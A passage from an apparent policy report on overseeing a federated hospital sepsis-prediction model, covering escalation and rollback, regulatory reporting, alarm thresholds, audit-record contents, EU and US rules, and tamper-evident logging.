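| C confirms a fault in version 2 | Manufacturer and coordinator, 4 hours | Manufacturer withdraws the version; coordinator pauses training | C returns to version 1 on its own |
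| The fault could affect other hospitals | A and B, the same day | Each pauses alerts or rolls back | The coordinator phones the duty manager |

C should be able to warn A and B directly. Those two hospitals treat about 450 patients with sepsis a year. If the fault lowers sensitivity by 20 percentage points, the software misses about 90 more of these patients a year, or about five during a three-week wait for the manufacturer to confirm the problem. If the warning proves wrong, A and B will have spent a few hours checking.

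Stopping the alerts doesn't repair the training, so the next version may inherit the fault if the coordinator has run further rounds from version 2's parameters. The coordinator should go back to the last parameters from before the fault and exclude the affected records.

In Europe, manufacturers are responsible for much of the escalation path. The Medical Device Regulation requires a surveillance system that can identify when preventive or corrective action is needed, and *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* explains that the manufacturer, rather than an outside auditor, would run the checks for drift. Afdideh and colleagues also advise manufacturers to document escalation pathways in their surveillance plans, so AEGIS raises alarms but does not specify who must respond to them.

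They also suggest setting the alarm to go off at a higher sensitivity than the minimum for a new version, though both thresholds were 0.65 in their sepsis test. If the alarm went off at 0.70 and sensitivity fell by 0.01 a month, the hospitals would have five months to prepare before the released version fell to 0.65.

### When no version is good enough

The hardest case is when the gate rejects the new version while the version in use is failing. Afdideh and colleagues write that this state "requires regulatory escalation beyond standard rollback". But a regulator can't provide a replacement the same night, so the hospital needs to have chosen a fallback beforehand.

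Rollback works if the update caused the fault, but does little if the cause lies in the data. In the AEGIS demonstration, one batch of corrupted records produced both the rejection and the alarm, and an older version would have received the same records. The hospital could instead use a simpler score, which nurses calculate from pulse, breathing rate, temperature and blood pressure, or work without any tool.

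A rough formula helps to compare these options:

patients recognised in time = s + (1 − s) × t × a

Here s is the share of septic patients whom staff recognise without an alert, t is the tool's sensitivity, and a is the share of true alerts that doctors act on. The formula assumes the tool is as sensitive for patients staff miss as for those they recognise, and it leaves out false alerts.

Suppose staff recognise 45% unaided while they rely on a tool, and 60% if they know they have none and check more often. Doctors act on 90% of true alerts. Version 2's sensitivity has fallen to 30%. Version 1 would reach 75% if the update is to blame, but only 35% if the lactate feed is broken. The nurses' score reaches 50% either way. Of 100 septic patients, staff would recognise:

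| Option | The update caused the fault | The lactate feed caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep version 2 | 60 | 60 |
| Roll back to version 1 | 82 | 62 |
| Use the nurses' score | 70 | 70 |
| No tool, and staff know it | 60 | 60 |
| No tool, and nobody has told them | 45 | 45 |

All these numbers are invented, but two results don't depend much on the exact values. A failing tool can be no better than having no tool, because people are reassured when they see no alert. Switching the tool off without telling staff is the worst choice, because they keep waiting for alerts that can't come.

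With these numbers, the hospital should start the nurses' score at once and look for the cause. It can run version 1 in the background on recent patients, and roll back if version 1 still finds most of those who had sepsis. The three hospitals together treat about 125 patients with sepsis in three months, enough to distinguish a sensitivity of 75% from one of 35%. Afdideh and colleagues propose always keeping earlier versions running in the background, so that a sudden rise in disagreement between versions serves as a warning. This would also keep the old version ready for a rollback.

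Staff need several things to work safely without the model:

- A clear notice on every screen, and at each handover, that the alerts are off.
- A list of patients whom the failing version scored as low risk in the past day, so that somebody can check them again.
- Written instructions for the simpler score, including whom to call at which value.
- Practice, because staff may have lost some of the skill while they relied on alerts.
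- More time. If scoring takes two extra minutes per patient every four hours, 60 patients need 12 hours of nursing a day.

The hospital could practise once or twice a year by switching the alerts off on one ward for a planned shift, with extra staff present. A drill would also show whether the phone numbers still work.

### Why the regulator may never hear of a slow decline

US rules require manufacturers, importers and hospitals to report certain events. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that would probably cause either if they happened again. They normally have 30 days, or five if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. The rules set a trigger, a recipient and a deadline, but they suit sudden failures better than gradual decline. The manufacturer would probably have to report it if version 2 stopped sending alerts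 for a whole night, but probably nobody would if its sensitivity fell from 75% to 65% over a year.

Babic and colleagues explain why reports of single events can miss a faulty device. If a device estimates an 80% chance that a patient has a disease and the patient doesn't have it, the device hasn't malfunctioned, because the estimate implies a 20% chance of no disease. If it gives 100 patients the same estimate and only 30 have the disease, something is clearly wrong, but the problem shows only across the group, and each report describes one event. Doctors who find a tool useless may also ignore it, in which case nobody files a report.

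The team examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, linked to a set of 823 FDA-cleared AI devices. About 91% described malfunctions. Two product types, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 63% of the reports. The team also states that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98%, but in its own breakdown the four largest product types accounted for only 82%. Many reports contain little information about the AI. Some of the glucose reports concerned users' mistakes, such as using expired test strips, and both reported deaths appear unrelated to the device. Every report lacked the location of the event and about a third lacked its date, which makes it hard to tell whether a device fails at one hospital or everywhere.

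The number of reports is a poor measure of safety because a careful manufacturer may file more than a careless one, and nobody knows how often each device is used. The two WAVE reports concerned a failure that could have killed someone.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every three months about significant changes in training data or conditions of use. This would cover gradual change, but manufacturers can report only the changes they know about. Paragon Health Institute, a US policy institute, suggests two further checks, repeating tests on existing data and creating registries that combine results from many health systems. Registries are the better way to find drift, because a locked model normally gives the same answers on the same stored data even when today's patients are different. Repeating the old tests would mainly detect changes to the software.

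Yang and colleagues call for response protocols that start when deterioration becomes clinically meaningful. For the sepsis model, the manufacturer could agree to notify the regulator if sensitivity across the three hospitals stayed five points below its original level for two quarters, even if nobody had identified a patient who was harmed.

### 120 false alarms a year

Close monitoring produces many alarms even when nothing is wrong. Suppose a federation grows to 20 hospitals, and each checks 10 measures every month. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the yearly total is

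20 × 12 × 10 × 0.05 = 120.

If four real declines also occurred and the checks found all of them, about 3% of the alarms would be real. The people answering the alarms would soon learn to dismiss them, as prescribers do with drug alerts.

Any way of cutting the number also makes real declines harder to find. Take a lasting decline of 2.5 standard errors in one measure at one hospital. With 40 septic patients a month, that would be a fall of about 17 percentage points in sensitivity. Assuming that each month's results are independent, the rules compare like this:

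| False alarm rate for each check | False alarms a year | Decline found in the first month | Found within three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, monthly | 120 | 80% | 99% |
| 1%, monthly | 24 | 57% | 92% |
| 0.1%, monthly | 2.4 | 28% | 62% |
| 5%, two months in a row | 6 | 0% | 77% |
| 0.1%, quarterly, on three months of patients | 0.8 | 0% | 89% |

Pooling three months of patient data gives fewer false alarms than the strictest monthly rule and finds more of the declines by the end of the quarter, but it sends no alerts in the first two months. That is far too long to wait if the failure is sudden, such as a broken data feed. The hospital could use daily checks with very strict limits for sudden failures and quarterly checks for gradual declines.

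Cutting the list from ten measures to three would reduce false alarms from 120 to 36, but the other seven measures would go unwatched. The coordinator could also respond only when at least four hospitals had an alarm on the same measure in the same month, which would happen by chance about twice a year. That rule would detect a fault in a shared version but miss a problem at hospital C alone.

A detector that raises no false alarms in testing may still raise some in use. The AEGIS drift score raised none in 100 batches of each size from the original hospital, but that result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 3%. At that rate, monthly checks at 20 hospitals, or 240 checks a year, would produce up to seven false alarms annually.

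The hospitals can send alarms to different people depending on how strong the signal is. A result that crosses the 5% limit could go on a list that an analyst at the hospital reads each month, while only a result that crosses the 0.1% limit would lead to a phone call to the manufacturer. Each hospital would then investigate about six false alarms a year, and the manufacturer would get two or three. The analyst also needs authority to call the manufacturer about a weaker signal, because she may know that the hospital changed its lactate analyser the week before.

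## What the decision records must contain

Suppose a patient at hospital C got antibiotics more than six hours late one night in March and suffered lasting kidney damage. His family complains the following February. By then the hospitals have installed version 3 of the sepsis model, and the doctor has answered hundreds of other alerts. An investigator needs to know which version produced the advice, which hospitals had trained it, who released it, and what the doctor saw and did.

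A decision record is a stored account of an output, a review or a release, with enough detail to show who decided what and on which version. An investigation needs four kinds of record, covering the case, the training round, the release and the escalation. Different organisations hold the information: the hospital knows what appeared on the screen, the coordinator knows which hospitals took part in training, and the manufacturer knows who approved the release.

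### Four linked records

Shared identifiers link the records. The case record names the version, the release record names the training round that produced that version, and the round's record names the hospitals. For the night in March, which is invented like the rest of the running example, they might contain the following:

| Record | Field | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Case number, version, time | C-48213, version 2, 14 March, 03:12 |
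| Case | Inputs as the model received them | Pulse 118, temperature 38.9 °C, lactate missing |
| Case | Output and threshold | Score 71, threshold 60 |
| Case | What the screen showed, to whom and when | "Possible sepsis", the score and its three main causes; senior doctor, 03:33 |
| Case | What the clinician did | Dismissed the alert after 9 seconds, reason "will monitor"; ordered antibiotics at 09:40 |
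| Training round | Round and starting model | Round 50, started from the model of round 49 |
| Training round | Hospitals and patients | A 6,000, B 3,000, C 1,000 |
| Training round | Software and settings | Training package 3.2, three passes over local data, secure aggregation |
| Training round | Data interface at each hospital | A 5, B 5, C 7 |
| Training round | Validation at each hospital | Sensitivity 84% at A, 80% at B, 65% at C |
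| Release | Version and its source | Version 2, from round 50 |
| Release | Results, limits and test data | 65% at the worst hospital, minimum 60%; code of the test file |
| Release | Decision, reasons and people | Manufacturer's safety head approved it on 29 January, all limits met; C's clinical AI lead installed it on 2 February |
| Escalation | Trigger | No answer to alert C-48213 by 03:27 |
| Escalation | Recipient, channel, acknowledgement | Senior doctor, by phone, 03:31 |
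| Escalation | Result | She opened the alert at 03:33 |

The missing lactate shows why the case record needs a copy of the screen. The result arrived at 03:40, seven minutes after the doctor dismissed the alert. The patient's chart now contains that lactate of 4.1, well above normal, and an investigator who read only the chart might think she had ignored it. The investigator would also want to know whether the next score, with the lactate included, set off a second alert.

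The software should store every score, including those that set off no alert, because without them nobody could investigate the patients the model missed. Scoring 200 patients every 15 minutes produces 19,200 scores a day, which is very little data for a hospital computer.

#### Fields for a training round

Most of the training fields come from Gorkhali and Shrestha, who recommend recording, for each training round, the model version, the participating institutions, the training configuration, the privacy settings, the aggregation method, each site's validation results and the approval status. They also recommend recording the version of the container image, which packages the training code with the other software it needs.

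Their list also includes an easily overlooked item, the version of each hospital's data interface, which converts local records into the model's inputs. Suppose hospital C's laboratory starts to report lactate in milligrams per decilitre instead of millimoles per litre. A lactate of 2 millimoles per litre then reaches the model as 18, even though the model hasn't changed. Only the interface version would point the investigator to the cause.

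Each record should name the model that the round started from, so that the investigator can trace every hospital that helped train a version, back through version 1 and any earlier models. The record of a single round lists only the hospitals that took part in that round. If the coordinator had paused C after round 49, the record of round 50 would list only A and B, although data from C's patients had influenced the model for 49 rounds.

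#### Fields for a release

For each release decision, AEGIS requires a log of the measured results, the limits, the dataset identifiers and hashes, the drift statistics with their p-values, and the reasons for the decision. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. It changes if the file changes, so an investigator can use it to check that the test dataset is the one the manufacturer used. Explicit reasons would have made it easier to see why AEGIS approved a candidate that its written rule would have sent to clinical review.

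Afdideh and colleagues' list for these decisions leaves out the people involved. When the gate sends a candidate to clinical review, the log would show that somebody had to validate it, but not who did or what they concluded. The manufacturer should add both, along with the number of patients in the incoming batch, because the drift score depends on that number.

Afdideh and colleagues ask that each batch of training data carry its source, collection period, labelling method, reviewers' identifiers and timestamps. If a reviewer turns out to have misunderstood the definition of sepsis, the manufacturer can then find every model version trained on that reviewer's labels.

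A version number is also of little use if nobody can run that version. The manufacturer should keep each released version runnable, so that the investigator can enter the recorded inputs and check whether the score is still 71. If it is 58, hospital C was probably running something other than the version 2 that the manufacturer released.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people recognise risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after sale and in use. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features, the article sets minimum contents, including the input data behind a match and the people who verified it, but it has no such list for medical software. A manufacturer could perhaps comply with logs that show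 which version ran and when it failed but omit what the doctor saw.

Article 19 requires the manufacturer to keep the automatic logs under its control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the hospital. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law sets a different rule. Dennstädt and colleagues list log-keeping among a hospital's duties, alongside monitoring under Article 26(5), and report that breaches of the high-risk duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For most medical devices, these duties should start in August 2028.

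Six months would be far too short here, because the hospital could delete the log of 14 March in mid-September, five months before the family complains. The hospital would be safer keeping case records for as long as it keeps the patient's chart, and writing down the reason, because data protection law doesn't let it keep personal data without one.

The words "under its control" also matter because the hospital may have almost no logs of its own if the sepsis model runs on the manufacturer's servers. In that case, its contract should entitle it to a copy of the manufacturer's logs, including after the contract ends.

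### What US rules require

The US rules for electronic health record software mainly concern what users can learn about a predictive tool in general. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the requirements for federal certification of this software. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users a set of facts about the tool, called source attributes.

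Nonalgorithmic's essay on the rules, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), counts 31 of these attributes. They included who built and funded the tool, its intended use, its training data, how well it performed, and how the developer would maintain it. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association, says users had to be able to open a plain-language description on the screen or through a link.

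ONC has now withdrawn this requirement, effective 28 December 2026. Its HTI-5 rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes the source attributes and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. Developers had told ONC that most clinical users did not engage with the information. That is a weak argument for removing it, because a hospital's AI committee may need the information even if doctors never open it.

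TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the requirement. Hospitals and clinicians objected that they would have to vet AI tools without standard disclosures. ONC may return to the subject in its next rule, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), but has not committed to new transparency requirements.

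Even the older rule would not have answered the family's questions, because source attributes describe a tool, not the advice it gave one patient on 14 March. HTI-5 keeps a requirement for users' feedback on individual interventions, which is closer to a case record. But that requirement covers only evidence-based tools, such as a reminder that follows a published guideline, so it does not apply to the sepsis model, which is predictive.

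Zhang and colleagues note that US privacy law also requires audit controls on systems that hold electronic patient data. A log of who opened a chart helps but doesn't show what advice was on the screen.

Much will therefore depend on contracts, as Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) predicts for many of the requirements that ONC removed. A hospital that buys the sepsis model could demand a version number on every alert, notice before each update, the information the source attributes used to cover, and access to the logs. Large hospital groups will probably get these terms more easily than hospital C would alone.

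### What a click on "accept" proves

When a doctor clicks "accept", the log records only that someone using her account clicked at that moment, not whether she read the alert, agreed with it or acted on it. She may have clicked because the alert covered the drug chart she was trying to read. On a ward where staff share computers, someone else may have clicked.

Doctors' clicks on alerts can differ a lot from the treatment they order, even when the totals look similar. Suppose doctors accept 60 of 100 alerts and dismiss 40. They order antibiotics for 45 of the patients whose alerts they accepted and for 12 of those whose alerts they dismissed. The acceptance rate is 60% and the treatment rate is 57%, yet in 27 cases the click and the treatment don't match. Doctors may have dismissed some of the 12 alerts because they were already treating the patient.

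The case record should also store clicks and orders separately, each with its time, because the sequence of events matters. If the doctor ordered antibiotics at 03:05 and the alert appeared at 03:12, accepting the alert shows that she agreed with the software, but the alert can't have influenced her order. A hospital that counted such cases as successes would overstate the model's benefit.

Clearer buttons would help a little, because "accept" could mean either "remove this alert" or "I have examined the patient". But a doctor in a hurry can click a button labeled "I have examined the patient" just as automatically.

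### Review time, edits and planted errors

To know whether doctors check the software's output, a hospital needs better evidence than clicks. The software can automatically measure how long doctors spend on each review and how much they edit, two measures that came up in the MHRA's workshops. Planting errors in the output takes more work, but it directly measures how often doctors catch them.

#### Review time

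Very short review times can be informative. A doctor who reads 240 words a minute can't have read all of a 240-word draft reply if she approves it after eight seconds. Eight seconds is much less informative for a sepsis alert, because she may have spent ten minutes at the bedside before opening it. Long times are even harder to interpret, because the alert may have stayed open while she answered the phone.

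Review time is also easy to game. If the hospital required 30 seconds per alert, doctors could open each one and wait. Over 3,000 alerts a year, that would take 25 hours without anyone looking more carefully. It seems better to look for patterns, such as a ward where the typical review time halves after an update, and ask the staff what happened.

#### Edit depth

Edit depth is the share of a draft that the clinician changes. It doesn't measure how important those changes are. In a 200-word note, correcting a dose from 5 mg to 0.5 mg could save a life but changes only one word, or 0.5% of the note. Rewriting a 20-word greeting changes 10%. A doctor who knows that the hospital counts edits can also change a few phrases in every note to appear to have reviewed it.

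Counting only edits to drugs, doses, diagnoses and follow-up dates would be more useful, but a fall in these edits after retraining could mean either that the drafts have improved or that doctors have begun to check less, as the MHRA's delegates feared. Someone has to compare a sample of unedited notes with recordings of the consultations to find out which.

#### Planted errors

Planted errors are most useful where real errors are rare, as in prescription renewals or clinical notes. They add little for sepsis alerts, because three in four alerts are already false and the hospital can usually identify the false ones later.

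The measured catch rate depends on which errors the hospital plants. In the earlier example, doctors caught 70% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones, or 40% overall. If the hospital planted only obvious errors, it would measure 70% and think its review was much better than it is. Copying real errors from past incidents is a sensible start, although it leaves out any kind of error that nobody has caught.

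Doctors may also learn to recognise the test. If the planted cases always arrive on Monday or involve patients nobody on the ward has met, staff will warn one another and check those cases carefully. The planted errors should therefore be rare and irregular.

The hospital needs nearly 100 planted errors before the update and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40% in the share that doctors catch. With 20 doctors, each would review about five in each period. At ten minutes a case, the 200 cases would take about 33 hours of doctors' time.

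Five cases are far too few to judge one doctor. A doctor who catches 60% of errors in the long run has about a 9% chance of catching at most one of five. Among 20 such doctors, one or two would probably look dangerously careless just by bad luck.

### Objections to keeping these records

#### Documentation takes time

In the survey that Dennstädt and colleagues cite, hospital representatives who felt unready for the AI Act mentioned the financial and logistical burden. Record-keeping could also burden clinicians. A doctor who had to spend one minute explaining her response to each of 3,000 alerts a year would spend 50 hours on explanations, many of them stock phrases such as "will monitor".

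Software can fill in nearly every field in the table without the clinician's help, including the version, the inputs, the score, the time and the order that followed. The hospital could ask for a written reason only in a small random sample of cases, or when a doctor dismisses an alert with a very high score. This would reduce the burden on clinicians, though somebody would still have to build and pay for the links between the three organisations' systems.

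#### The records monitor staff

A log that times a doctor's decisions to the second can also be used to supervise her. If managers use it to rank staff, doctors will wait out the 30 seconds and rewrite the greetings, and the hospital will lose its best evidence of how well its review works. The figures for planted errors suggest that such a ranking would also largely reflect chance.

Staff representatives and the hospital could agree that managers see results only for groups of, say, ten or more clinicians, and that a small safety team holds the individual data. The team would open a named record if a patient was harmed or the doctor asked. This wouldn't fully answer the objection, because investigating the night in March requires identifying the doctor. The hospital should at least keep a record of who views the logs.

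#### The records reveal patients to other hospitals

Hospital C can keep its case records on site and send the coordinator only totals, but totals can still reveal information about individual patients. If C reports that the model detected 65 of 100 septic patients, and a month later 65 of 101, the other hospitals learn that the model missed the one new patient. A breakdown by age and ward might identify him. Reporting every three months and combining small groups would reduce this risk but delay warnings.

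Replacing the patient's hospital number with its hash offers little protection. If the number has seven digits, a computer can hash all ten million possibilities in seconds and find the match. A random case number is safer if only the hospital keeps the list linking it to the patient.

The coordinator's log should not contain each hospital's model updates either, because that would undo secure aggregation. Each hospital could instead store its own updates and send the coordinator only their hashes. If version 2 later failed, hospital C could show its update to an investigator, who would check it against the hash. This would help with accidental faults such as the lactate coefficient of −0.50, but a dishonest hospital could still send one update and log the hash of another.

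#### A recorded override can become evidence in court

A record showing that a doctor dismissed an alert after 9 seconds would look bad in a lawsuit. A doctor who fears this may follow every alert, including the false ones. The hospital makes the problem worse if it requires doctors to give reasons only when they dismiss an alert, because dismissal then looks like a departure from normal practice.

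The records can also protect her by showing the court that the lactate result of 4.1 arrived after her decision and that three in four alerts on her ward were false. Without them, the court would have the chart with that result and her memory of a night eleven months earlier. Whether this evidence outweighs the nine seconds would depend on the country's law and on what she had done before she opened the alert. A hospital could reduce the pressure by recording followed and dismissed alerts in the same detail and telling staff in advance who can demand the records.

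### How to make changes to a log visible

Someone who expects blame may want to alter a record afterwards. FLA³, a platform built by Zhang and colleagues, logs each decision about whether a hospital may take part. The log is append-only, and the platform can sign each entry with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the entry has changed.

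Signing each entry doesn't reveal whether somebody has deleted one. Each entry can also include the hash of the one before it, so that if an entry is missing, the hash in the next one won't match. If hospitals A, B and C send one another their latest hash every night, none of them can later change the entries it covers without the others being able to detect it. These methods protect false entries as well as true ones. If a colleague dismissed the alert under the senior doctor's account, the log will contain the wrong name with a valid signature.
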